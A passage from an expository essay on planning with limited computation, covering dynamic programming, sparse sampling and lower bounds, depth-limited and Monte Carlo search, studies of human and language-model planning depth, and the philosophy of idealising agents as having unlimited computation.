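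It may seem to contradict the formula T × S × a × o, which is only proportional to T. The difference lies in what the work is measured against. A horizon of one million takes seven digits to write, and a horizon of ten million takes eight. One more digit therefore means ten times as many timesteps, and ten times as much work for dynamic programming. The work is exponential in the number of digits because it is proportional to the number itself. (Exact answers cost somewhat more, since the values may need an extra binary digit at every timestep, but the work remains polynomial in T.)

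The tree grows exponentially in T itself, which is far worse. Going from 50 timesteps to 51 adds 2 per cent to the work of dynamic programming but makes the tree 20 times larger. Going from 50 to 500, which adds one digit to T, multiplies the work of dynamic programming by 10 and the size of the tree by about 10⁵⁸⁵.

Balaji and colleagues' result would matter to the driver only over absurdly long horizons. With 10¹⁸ timesteps, dynamic programming on her 1,000 states would take more than 600,000 years. If nothing in the city were random, she could use the doubling method instead. It would cover the horizon in sixty rounds, each comparing 1,000 midpoints for each of a million pairs of states, and her machine would finish in about a minute. With randomness, no method can achieve a comparable speed in every case.

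An infinite horizon can be easier to plan for than a long finite one. If the driver discounts future rewards and never has to stop, she faces the same future each time she returns to a state, so one action per state is enough. Linear programming finds these actions in polynomial time. With a deadline, the best action in a state may keep changing as time runs out.

### Sampling the future

If there are too many states to list, an agent might look only at a sample of them. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) gives a method for an agent with a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. The agent tries each action C times from the present state, then does the same from every state returned, until it has looked T timesteps ahead. It then works backwards through this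 smaller tree, averaging over the samples and maximising over the actions.

The amount of computation is about (aC)ᵀ, which does not depend on the number of states. The method works even with infinitely many states, for the same reason that an opinion poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. The agent needs only a good estimate of the next states' average value, not the probability of each one. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample size and the spread of the values.

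The work still grows exponentially with the horizon, and the safe value of C is large. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and that the agent counts each timestep half as much as the one before, so no policy can be worth more than 2. The agent has four actions and will accept a loss of 0.5. Kearns and colleagues' formula then requires it to look six timesteps ahead and draw about 580,000 samples per action, which makes a tree of about 10³⁸ branches. Kearns and colleagues suggest drawing fewer samples at later timesteps, which reduces the work to roughly its square root, and merging repeated states.

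Sampling would take the driver more work than searching her full tree, and she already knows the probabilities that it would estimate. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives the amount of sampling needed for a fixed horizon when only o states can follow each action. Leaving out constants, it is T⁵(ao)ᵀ/ε², where ε is the error that the agent will tolerate and each reward lies between 0 and 1. Her full tree has only (ao)ᵀ endpoints. Sampling is useful when an action can lead to a huge number of states, or when the agent has only a simulator.

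Kearns and colleagues also proved that some exponential growth is unavoidable for an agent that relies on a simulator. In a maze where every passage forks in two and no passages rejoin, after T forks there are 2ᵀ dead ends. One of them, chosen at random, holds a prize. The simulator shows no prize until the agent queries the right dead end, so an agent that reliably finds the prize must query a substantial share of them. The state is the full sequence of turns, so there are no duplicate states to merge.

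The proof counts questions to the simulator, not steps of computation, so it needs no assumption about P and PSPACE. For the same reason, it does not cover a planner that can read the simulator's code. Such a planner might find the prize immediately.

### Lower bounds and ways around them

The maze is hard because knowing about one passage doesn't help the agent judge another. Some structure might make planning easier. Suppose the planner knows d numerical features of every state and action, such as the length of the road and its usual traffic, and that the value of each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards, is a weighted sum of these features. Then only the d weights are unknown, and a few well-chosen questions might reveal them.

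*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that the exponential growth can remain even when the optimal action values are a linear function of d known features. In the worst case, any planner that reliably acts well over T steps needs a number of simulator queries that is exponential in d or in T, whichever is smaller. The bound is min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᵀ)), where Ω means "at least in proportion to".

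Their proof uses the fact that when d numbers describe each action, there can be exponentially many actions whose features are almost unrelated, so testing one reveals very little about the rest. One of these actions is the best in every state where the choice matters. The planner can try the actions one by one, which takes exponentially many questions in d. It can also look for small differences among the random rewards at the last timestep, but these differences shrink exponentially as the horizon T grows, so detecting them takes exponentially many questions in T.

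Weisz and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a polynomial number of questions is enough under the stronger assumption that the features fit the values of every policy, not just the best one.

Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026), in *Graph Sparse Sampling*, found another way to avoid the exponential growth. In Kearns and colleagues' method, each action gets its own sample of next states, which makes the tree branch. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman instead draw one shared sample of C states for each timestep and use it to judge every action in every state of the previous timestep. T timesteps need only T × C samples. To correct for the sharing, they weight each sampled state by the probability density of reaching it by the action in question, divided by the density with which the planner drew it.

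They proved that the number of samples has to grow only as about T⁵, and the arithmetic as about T⁹, for the planner to choose a nearly best first action with high probability. Doubling the horizon multiplies the samples by about 32. The proof for this case assumes that

- there are finitely many actions and the planner tries them all,
- rewards are bounded, and the planner knows the exact value of every state it samples at the end of the horizon,
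- the planner can calculate the probability density of each transition, and
- no next state is more than D times as likely under any action as under the shared sampling rule.

The last condition, called overlap, is the main reason the exponential growth can be avoided. The number of samples also grows with D², so it stays polynomial in T if D is constant or grows as a power of T. But the forking maze has 2ᵗ positions after t forks, and each turn leads to exactly one of them, so even a rule that samples them all equally gives D = 2ᵗ. Graph Sparse Sampling therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound.

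Using overlap can also require a lot of computation in problems with many variables. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman give a simple example in which the state is a point in n dimensions that moves a limited distance at each timestep, and the planner samples evenly from everywhere it could have reached. Over T timesteps, the number of samples grows as T^(5+2n), or T¹¹ in three dimensions. In 100 dimensions, with 50 timesteps, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁸, far larger than the driver's tree. This sampling rule brings back the curse of dimensionality, but a better rule can require much less computation. The planner did well in simulated control tasks with horizons of up to 50 timesteps. But those tests relied on shortcuts that the proof does not cover, and Lev-Yehudi and Indelman acknowledge that the tests do not isolate the effect of the horizon.

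### When the claim is true

An exact version of the exponential claim has to count the histories that the agent must keep apart. Sort the histories at each timestep into groups, so that any two in the same group meet the three conditions for merging, and let N(t) be the number of groups at timestep t. If the agent can tell which group a history belongs to, dynamic programming takes

a × o × (N(1) + N(2) + … + N(T)) evaluations.

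The number of operations is exponential in T exactly when the sum of the N(t) is. If a fixed list of S states captures everything that matters, N(t) is at most S and the computation takes at most T × S × a × o operations. If no two histories can merge, N(t) is (ao)ᵗ⁻¹ and the computation takes slightly more than (ao)ᵀ operations. Backward induction that never merges histories takes about (ao)ᵀ operations in either case.

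It has been proved that no method can avoid exponential growth in the worst case, but only when the agent must learn about its problem by querying a simulator. If the agent has a written description of the problem instead, a shortcut may exist even when no histories merge. It is a conjecture that no shortcut works for every problem with hidden or compactly described states, and this conjecture implies that PSPACE is larger than P.

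## What planners with limited computing power do instead

If the driver cannot merge enough histories to finish the calculation, she still has to choose a road. Practical planners do only part of backward induction. Some stop the search early, some follow only a few branches, and some look up values they learned beforehand. Strong game programs often combine all three.

### Searching to a fixed depth

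*Depth-limited search* builds the tree for only k timesteps, where k is much smaller than T:

1. List every history that can follow within the next k timesteps.
2. Score each one by adding the rewards collected so far to an estimate, W(s), of what the agent can still collect from the state s where the history stops.
3. Work back to the present by ordinary backward induction.

The planner accounts for everything after the cut-off only through W. If the driver looks five junctions ahead instead of 50, each search takes her machine 3 milliseconds.

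She would normally take only the first road of the resulting plan and search again at the next junction, which is called *replanning*. Over 50 junctions, this takes her about a sixth of a second. Each new search includes streets further ahead, so she can correct a bad estimate if she has not yet passed the turning. But she may not make the later choices she assumed when she picked a road, whereas backward induction guarantees that an agent with stable preferences will.

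The quality of W matters a lot. Suppose the driver looks one road ahead. The bridge road takes 10 minutes and leaves her 30 minutes from home by the best route. The ring road takes 15 minutes and leaves her 20 minutes from home.

| Her estimate of the rest of the trip | Bridge road | Ring road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 10 + 30 = 40 | 15 + 20 = 35 | ring |
| ten minutes too long for both | 10 + 40 = 50 | 15 + 30 = 45 | ring |
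| judged by distance on the map | 10 + 12 = 22 | 15 + 18 = 33 | bridge |
| none | 10 | 15 | bridge |

If her estimates are exact, she makes the ideal choice by looking one step ahead, because the recursion uses only the value of the next state, not the calculation behind it. An error that is the same for both roads doesn't change her choice. The ring road is actually five minutes faster, so she chooses wrongly only if she underestimates the time for the rest of the bridge route by over five minutes more than for the rest of the ring route. When she estimates from the map, that difference is 16 minutes, because the bridge road ends close to her home but the streets in between are slow, so she takes the bridge.

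### How much an early stop can cost

An agent that discounts the future by 0.99 per timestep multiplies a reward t timesteps away by 0.99ᵗ. That factor is about 0.37 for a reward 100 steps away and about 0.007 for one 500 steps away. Discounting therefore limits how much value the agent can lose by ending its lookahead early.

Let γ be the discount factor, and suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Over an endless future the agent can collect at most 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. If it plans k timesteps ahead, counts nothing beyond them and replans at every step, it loses at most

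γᵏ / (1−γ)

compared with the ideal agent. Rewards after the cut-off cannot add up to more than this, so the best k-step total is within this distance of the ideal agent's value. Replanning cannot take the agent below that total, because one step later it could always continue the old plan, and the extra reward that has come into view is never negative.

| Timesteps searched | Weight of a reward at the cut-off | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
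|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 37 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.7 |

The guarantee is useful when the agent looks 500 timesteps ahead, but a tree like the driver's would have about 10⁶⁵⁰ endpoints at that depth. At the depths the driver can reach, the agent might lose almost everything. Shallow search has a strong guarantee of this kind only if the agent discounts the future steeply. With a discount factor of 0.5 per timestep, looking five steps ahead leaves at most about 3 per cent of the possible total at risk.

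A good estimate at the cut-off helps more than a deeper search. If the estimate W is never wrong by more than ε, the agent may overrate one action by γᵏε and underrate another by as much, so it loses at most 2γᵏε on a single decision. It may repeat the mistake at every later decision, which raises the maximum loss to 2γᵏε/(1−γ). With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a search depth of k = 5 and ε = 0.1, the maximum loss is 0.19 for one decision and 19 for the whole future. Halving ε halves both figures. To halve them by searching deeper, the agent would have to look 69 timesteps further ahead.

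All these limits apply to the loss in discounted rewards. If an agent cares about the five-hundredth timestep as much as the next one, and its programmer added the discount only to make the calculation easier, the limits don't bound how much the agent loses by its own preferences.

### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* reaches further ahead by exploring the tree unevenly. The program starts with only the present state and repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

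1. Move down through the part of the tree built so far. In each state, try any untested action first. Otherwise choose the action x with the highest Q(x) + c√(ln N / n(x)), where Q(x) is the average result after x, n(x) is the number of times the program has tried x there, N is its number of visits to the state, and c is a constant.
2. On reaching a state outside the tree, add it.
3. Play on from there with random actions to the end, and note the result. (Some programs use an estimate W instead.)
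4. Include that result in the average of every action along the path.

The square-root term is large for actions the program has rarely tried, so the program returns to them now and then but spends most of its simulations on actions that have done well. Sparse sampling, by contrast, gives every action the same number of samples.

Like backward induction, the method judges an early action by what follows it. But it does not examine every possible continuation, and it averages simulated outcomes instead of explicitly taking the maximum over later actions. As the simulations concentrate on the better actions, these averages move towards the maximum. Over a finite horizon, the chance of picking the best first action approaches certainty as the number of simulations grows. With a limited number, the program may never try the one reply that refutes its plan.

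### Learned values

A planner can also do much of the work before it faces the decision. Suppose the driver keeps an estimate for each junction and corrects it whenever she passes. Her estimate for one junction is 20 minutes from home. She drives for 6 minutes and reaches another junction, for which her estimate is 18. The trip now looks like 24 minutes, so she moves her first estimate a tenth of the way towards that, to 20.4. In terms of rewards, the rule is

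W(s) ← W(s) + α [ r + γW(s′) − W(s) ]

where r is the reward she has just received, s′ is the next state and α is the size of the correction. It resembles one step of backward induction, with a single observed outcome in place of the average over all outcomes. This version evaluates whatever she usually does. *Q-learning*, a related method, stores a value for each action and uses the highest of them at s′, which restores the maximum.

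Information still travels backwards from the end. If she starts with no idea of the distances, she learns only about the last junction on her first trip, and extends this knowledge towards the start on later trips. She gives up the systematic order and the coverage of every state. When there are too many states to store, programmers train a neural network to produce W, and the network gives similar values to states that it represents as similar. The network can be very accurate on familiar states and badly wrong on unfamiliar ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, combined learned values with Monte Carlo tree search.

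### Why shallow planning often worked

In the 2010s, researchers used rewards to train neural networks to play many video games well, even though the networks began by exploring at random. Anyone reasoning from the worst case, a problem like the forking maze, would have expected this to fail.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan collected 155 standard deterministic test problems to find out why it often succeeded (*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, 2023). The collection included 67 problems from Atari games, 55 game levels from a set called Procgen, and 33 grid mazes, with horizons of 10 to 200 timesteps. They listed every state, tens of millions for some problems, and used dynamic programming to calculate how good each action would be if the agent acted at random from then on.

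Choosing the action with the highest value on this crude measure was optimal at every step in 104 of the 155 problems. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. Most of those 51 needed only a few steps of proper lookahead before the random play.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure of difficulty. Their planner tries every sequence of k actions, completes each one with m random playouts, and keeps the first action of the sequence with the best average. Over T timesteps it samples T²aᵏm timesteps of play, or T²aᴴ if we write

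H = k + logₐ m.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H with which the planner finds an optimal policy at least half the time. For the first 50 timesteps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2. With three actions to choose from, the planner therefore needs at most about 180 million timesteps of play, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

Random play is useful for judging positions when a good position is good even for a player who plays badly afterwards. If every correct action earns a point, the effective horizon barely depends on T. This remains true if the agent receives all its points at the end, because the random playouts continue to the end. But if only one sequence of actions earns any reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as large as T.

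Researchers chose these test problems partly because learning algorithms could make progress on them, so the two-thirds figure does not apply to decision problems in general. None of the test problems involved chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, a follow-up from 2023, extended the idea to problems with chance, where an agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of actions.

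### Ke's model of limited foresight

Economists had their own version of an agent who looks a few steps ahead and guesses the rest. Ke (2019), in *Boundedly rational backward induction*, derived one from assumptions about which decision trees the agent prefers. When she evaluates a tree, she takes the best option at each choice within the first κ stages, as in backward induction. Beyond that, she values a choice between options worth u₁, …, uₙ at

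f⁻¹( [ f(u₁) + … + f(uₙ) ] / n )

where f is an increasing function. If f(u) = u, this is the ordinary average. The more sharply f curves upwards, the closer the result comes to the best option, and the more sharply it curves downwards, the closer it comes to the worst. Ke suggests that the agent may have only a vague impression of the distant part of the tree, or may be unable to predict her own later choices and so treat them as random.

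In one of Ke's examples, where κ is 1, the agent can take 1.8, enter a branch that offers 0 or 1, or enter a branch where she can either take 2 or go on to a final choice between 0, 1.5 and 3. The final choice is beyond her foresight, so she values it at the ordinary average of its outcomes, 1.5. That makes the second branch worth 2, and she enters it intending to take the 2. Once there, she can see the 3 and takes that instead. The ideal agent would also have ended with 3, but would have planned from the start to take it.

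If we raise the certain payment from 1.8 to 2.5, she takes it and never finds the 3. Replanning led her to the best option in the original example only because her first move happened to keep it open.

With κ = 0 and the ordinary average, Ke's agent picks the branch that would be best if she acted at random afterwards. This rule was optimal in two-thirds of Laidlaw and colleagues' problems, so an agent with no foresight beyond her next action would have acted perfectly in those.

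Ke's agent can still have incentives that the ideal agent doesn't. Removing the 0 from the distant choice between 0, 1.5 and 3 raises the value she puts on that choice from 1.5 to 2.25, so she might give something up to have the 0 removed. The ideal agent would give up nothing, because it knows it would never take the 0.

### How far ahead people look

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, studied which branches people leave out when they plan. Their 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen. From each box, two buttons led to two other boxes, and each move won or lost a known amount. They had to plan up to eight moves, and eight moves can be made in 256 different sequences. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140, depending on the group) but could lead to a gain of 140.

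A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77 per cent of the volunteers' choices. In the best model, which predicted 91 per cent, people may stop following a sequence at any point but are more likely to stop just after a large loss. They are also drawn to boxes that have given large rewards in the past. People in the 140 group did no worse by stopping at the large loss, because an equally good sequence always avoided it. People in the 70 group did worse by stopping there, because the gain of 140 more than made up for the loss, yet Huys and colleagues found no sign that this group pruned less. Unlike alpha-beta pruning, the volunteers' pruning sometimes dropped branches that would have changed the answer.

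Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, measured planning depth in a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions. They fitted a model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by simple patterns, searches the most promising lines first, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They defined planning depth as the length of the line of best play that the fitted model found, and for most players it was between four and six moves.

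Thirty people then played five sessions each. Their strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, enough to score about 63 per cent against their former selves. van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, and found no improvement in how the players judged positions. Planning depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. But people given 20 seconds per move instead of 5 planned further ahead and played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

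Estimates of how many moves ahead players look depend on the fitted model, and the players themselves reported looking less far ahead. Their plans are also vaguer about later moves than about the first few. Still, players seem to start with very short plans and look further ahead as they gain experience. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people about 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. A model that looks one move ahead and plays out about six imaginary games accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in how fair people expected each game to be, compared with 65 per cent for a model that searches about five moves deep. The simpler model examined about one five-hundredth as many positions.

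People may also adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the task. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, participants collected gems in problems that required planning one to eight steps ahead. The planner that best matched their first attempt usually looked only as many steps ahead as the problem required.

### What language models do

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can compare the futures a model describes with the move it makes. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play van Opheusden and colleagues' game against one another. The developers of some of these models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, release only summaries of the reasoning, so the analysis covered 14 models with complete records, among them DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and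 GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers then used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 written records into search trees.

On average, each model's longest line was between 1 and 3.5 moves long, counting both sides' moves. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but once Chen and colleagues controlled for this, looking deeper made no detectable difference. They then tried to predict each move from its tree. One formula worked back from the deepest positions, as backward induction does, and another scored only the positions right after each first move. The shallow formula predicted better for every model they fitted. When the two formulas disagreed, the shallow one was right 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times.

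Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Removing the final conclusion and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When they put back only the paragraphs on the move's immediate consequences, the choice changed in less than 5 per cent of cases. Restoring the deeper analysis as well reduced that share by at most two more percentage points.

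This is good evidence that the written lookahead had little effect on the choice in this game. The models may still have taken the future into account, because a quick judgement of a position can reflect what usually follows, as a learned value does. Chen and colleagues add that relying on shallow evaluation may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable further ahead.

Such predictions do get worse. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, gave four models the formal rules of 35 games and asked what state would follow from given moves:

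| Model | Exactly right after one step | Exactly right after five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 81% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31% | 13% |

Newer models have the same difficulty in longer games. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 played the matchstick game Nim perfectly and noughts and crosses almost perfectly. At Connect Four, each model played ten games against a Monte Carlo tree search with 5,000 simulations and won none. The models made about ten moves per game on average, although perfect play by both sides fills almost the whole board.

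In *GameHorizon Suite* (2026), which tests models on video games, GPT-6 Astra completed 45 per cent of the long tasks, while ten of the twelve models completed 10 per cent or less. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for a 3D world in which a chain of events unfolds correctly. On 13-step chains, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as much as on short chains. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, another coding tool, perhaps because it could check its work along the way.

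Planning several steps at once has mixed effects. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model became less accurate when it had to predict three actions instead of one. But in *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B won 33 per cent of its games when it planned one step at a time and 54 per cent when it planned ten.

Depth alone may not explain why language models fail in games. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B on games that require a chain of up to ten best responses, each to the one before. The chain has no branches, so each further level adds one step of work instead of multiplying the work. The models were generally accurate when they were told how many steps ahead the opponent reasoned, and much less accurate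 when they had to infer this from the opponent's past moves.

### When a bounded planner acts as if it had done the full calculation

A planner with limited computing power makes the same choice as the ideal agent when its errors don't change which action it ranks first. For example, the player in Cayley's puzzle who treats his next draw as his last undervalues drawing again by five-sixths of a pound, whether he holds the 2 or the 3. With the 2, drawing is better than keeping his ticket by £1.50, so he still draws. With the 3, drawing is better by only a sixth of a pound, so the error makes him keep his ticket.

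A planner will choose the best action if that action's value exceeds the next best's by more than twice the planner's largest error in estimating action values. This condition only has to hold at the decisions the planner meets. Even where it fails, the planner may still choose correctly, because errors that affect all actions equally do not change their ranking.

A planner can still choose wrongly when the gap is large if its estimate misses the reason for the gap. In the forking maze, the correct first turn is worth the whole prize to an ideal agent that knows where the prize is. A planner that judges passages by random play gives them almost equal values, so its error is about as large as the gap. To act as the ideal agent would, it needs some sign of the prize within the range of its search, such as small rewards along the way, or a value learned on earlier visits. A driver who has often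 been stuck at the bridge will avoid it without searching, but if the bridge has never closed before, a driver may head straight for it even when the ideal agent would have a strong incentive to go round.

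## Kinds of idealisation and when each is acceptable

The ideal agent goes round the bridge because it has worked through every way the journey could turn out, which no real driver can do. Its unlimited computation is an *idealisation*, an assumption that theorists put into a model although they know it is false of the thing they are modelling. Physicists have used such assumptions since Galileo, and philosophers of science have defended them in several ways. Whether a conclusion about the ideal agent also holds for a real driver depends partly on which defence applies.

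### Idealisation, abstraction and approximation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes idealisation from two similar practices. To *abstract* is to leave something out. A model of the solar system that gives only the planets' positions over time is incomplete, but it need not contain anything false. To *approximate* is to be slightly wrong, such as by saying that a wall clock's pendulum takes two seconds to swing back and forth when it takes a little longer. To *idealise* is to suppose something untrue, such as that an ice rink has no friction.

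The same formula can serve as an approximation or as part of an idealisation. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, gives the example of a body that falls from rest through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ the strength of the drag, its speed after t seconds is

v = (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt))

which is close to gt while μt is small. A physicist who uses gt for this body is approximating. A physicist who reasons about a second, imaginary body, which falls in a vacuum at exactly gt, is idealising. Either way the error is the same. With μ at 0.1 per second, gt is 5 per cent too high after one second and 58 per cent too high after ten.

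The difference matters because an imaginary system can have properties that the real one never comes near. If a ball of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer cigar, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. But an infinitely long cigar would be a cylinder of radius 1, whose ratio is 2, so the cylinder gives the wrong ratio for very long cigars, however long they are. Norton contrasts this with a ball cut in half and lengthened by a straight tube between the halves. Its ratio approaches 2 as the tube gets longer, so the cylinder gives approximately the right ratio when the tube is very long.

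In the driver's problem, leaving out the colour of her car is an abstraction, and rounding her journey times to the nearest minute is an approximation. Giving her unlimited computation is an idealisation, because it replaces her with an imaginary driver.

### Assumptions to remove later

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin used the term *Galilean idealisation* for simplifying a scientific problem to make it solvable, then putting the complications back one at a time. McMullin argued that if the model improves as they go back in, it must have fitted the real structure fairly well from the start. According to Bakshi's *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind* (2022), McMullin's reason was that nobody could expect a badly fitting model to keep improving in this way.

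*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) re-examines one of McMullin's examples, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. Bohr kept the nucleus fixed and applied Newton's mechanics to the electron, although it moves fast enough for relativity to matter. His model still gave a value close to the measured one for the Rydberg constant, which sets the wavelengths of hydrogen's light. Arnold Sommerfeld then added relativity. His version accounted for fine detail in the spectrum that Bohr's had missed and agreed with Bohr's for slow electrons.

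Wayne (2010), in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, objects that even Galileo's pendulum fails McMullin's test. The ideal pendulum swings for ever. Galileo thought that air resistance grows in proportion to speed, and if it did, physicists could correct the model exactly. But part of the resistance grows with the square of the speed, and the corrected equation then has no exact solution. Physicists can calculate the motion as precisely as they like, but first they must assume that the pendulum keeps swinging regularly and slows down gradually. They know this from watching pendulums, so Wayne concludes that theory alone does not justify the correction.

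This seems too strict a test. Luo and Chua ask only that a somewhat more realistic model support the simple one over some range of conditions. Sommerfeld's model of the atom met that standard even though he knew nothing about the inside of a proton. By the same standard, the ideal pendulum is a good guide to the next few swings but not to the next hour of motion.

### Assumptions that make no difference

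The *minimalist* defence, which Michael Weisberg set out in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) and Michael Strevens developed in 2008, applies to models that keep only the causes that make a difference to what the scientist wants to explain. It does not depend on correcting the model later. For example, physicists explaining why a low-pressure gas halves in volume when the pressure on it doubles often assume that its molecules never collide. The molecules do collide, but the gas behaves as if they didn't. For Strevens, the false assumption is a way of pointing out that collisions are irrelevant, so putting them back would add nothing to the explanation.

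Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, answers that many successful models misdescribe the factors that make the difference. Water boils at a sharp temperature, yet the standard mathematics gives a perfectly sharp change only for infinitely many particles. That assumption distorts the process that produces the boiling, so we cannot dismiss it as a falsehood about something irrelevant. Rice defends such models on the grounds that systems with very different parts can share the same large-scale behaviour, and a distorted model can be one of those systems.

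Norton had already questioned whether physicists need the infinite system at all. He argues that they use the trend in a property as the number of particles grows, and that this trend describes large finite systems very accurately. The infinite system itself can violate the conservation of energy, as when an endless chain of weights joined by springs starts moving by itself. If Norton is right, it is safer to follow a property through increasingly ideal cases than to infer it from the ideal case alone.

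### Assumptions that stay for good

Angela Potochnik argued in 2017 that some idealisations are permanent. Because people have limited minds and particular purposes, a false assumption that brings out an important causal pattern may serve them better than the truth would. In such cases, scientists do not try to remove the assumption. She adds that they put little effort into controlling its influence, and she does not regard this as a failing.

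Luo and Chua accept that no scientist will ever have a complete and undistorted description to return to, but they think Potochnik's argument counts only against demanding one. Scientists check idealised models piecemeal, against better models and measurements. They can therefore keep an assumption permanently and still test it each time they draw a new conclusion from it.

### Which kind is unlimited computation?

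Giving an agent unlimited computation is a Galilean idealisation if the theorist does it for convenience and plans to restore the limits later. There is no single way to restore them, though. Drag adds one term to the equation for a falling body, but a theorist who limits an agent's computation must decide which branches it follows, where it stops and how it guesses the rest. If thinking uses up resources, the agent must also decide how long to think, and making that decision uses up more of them.

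In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) found the same problem in economics. In 1921 Frank Knight gave his model of economic man perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. He later remarked that this man was really a slot machine, with no intelligence, because he had nothing left to work out. Making him realistic would require giving him the ability to reason, which is far harder than taking away his foresight and making his future uncertain.

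Potochnik's view fits the fact that theorists have used the ideal agent for decades and don't plan to stop. The view explains why they find the assumption useful, but it can't show that a particular conclusion is true of a bounded agent.

Theorists who use the ideal agent to find out what real agents have an incentive to do rely on the minimalist defence. They assume that the incentive comes from the agent's preferences and beliefs, and that the limits on its computation make no difference. This assumption can hold for one conclusion about an agent and fail for another. In Cayley's puzzle, a player who looks one draw ahead makes the same choice as the ideal agent when he holds the 2, but a different choice when he holds the 3.

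### Easy for the theorist, impossible for the agent

Assuming a frictionless plane simplifies the physicist's calculation by removing a force, and the block sliding down the plane doesn't calculate anything. An ideal agent also simplifies the theorist's work, but only by giving the agent more to compute. A theorist can assume that a driver follows the policy with the highest expected utility and reason from there without knowing the policy. A driver who had to find that policy herself might never leave the first junction, because the calculation could take too long. A real driver is harder to theorise about, because what she does depends on her habits, her guesses and the branches she overlooks.

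This inversion removes a check that physicists rely on. They can polish a plane and see whether the block's motion approaches the frictionless case. Nobody can run a similar check for a driver with 50 junctions ahead and no histories to merge, because even a much faster machine can extend the calculation by only a few junctions.

Theorists can't always work out what the ideal agent would do either. If each of the driver's 4⁵⁰ routes has its own unrelated utility, no one will ever know which road the agent would take first. Theorists can prove only those things about the ideal agent that follow without a full search, as in the race to 100. A bounded agent could act on the same short argument there if it found it. But some short arguments rely on the agent having done the search. For example, a one-line proof shows that the ideal agent makes the correct first turn in the forking maze, without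 showing which turn is correct.

### When the assumption does not affect the conclusion

The most direct condition for accepting an idealisation is that correcting it would not change the conclusion. Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, whom Rice quotes, call an idealisation harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the predicted value. Suppose the driver knows the ring road will be faster than the bridge road, whatever the traffic and whichever roads she takes afterwards. She then has an incentive to take the ring road however little she can compute, so the idealisation is harmless.

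Idealisation is much harder to justify when studying incentives to get help with thinking. A driver with 50 junctions ahead might pay for a faster computer, more time to decide or advice from someone who has already worked out the route. The ideal agent would pay for none of these, because it is assumed to have all the computation it could use. A theorist who found no such incentives in the ideal agent would therefore have learned nothing about real drivers.

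In less obvious cases it can be hard to tell whether the condition holds. The surest way to check is to solve the problem without the false assumption, but theorists usually make the assumption because they can't do that.

### When the error has a known direction or size

A false assumption may also be acceptable if it changes the answer in a known direction or by a known amount. Ignoring drag, for example, always makes the calculated speed of a falling body too high. Similarly, no bounded agent can have a higher expected utility than an ideal agent with the same beliefs and preferences. In Cayley's puzzle, the ideal agent expects about £3.54, and the player who looks one draw ahead expects £3.50.

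The ideal agent's performance is a ceiling on how well a bounded agent can do, but it doesn't show what the bounded agent will do or has an incentive to do. A theorist who infers these from the ideal agent can err in either direction. A driver who has never known the bridge to close lacks an incentive that the ideal agent has, while Ke's agent with limited foresight might pay to remove a distant bad option, which the ideal agent has no incentive to do.

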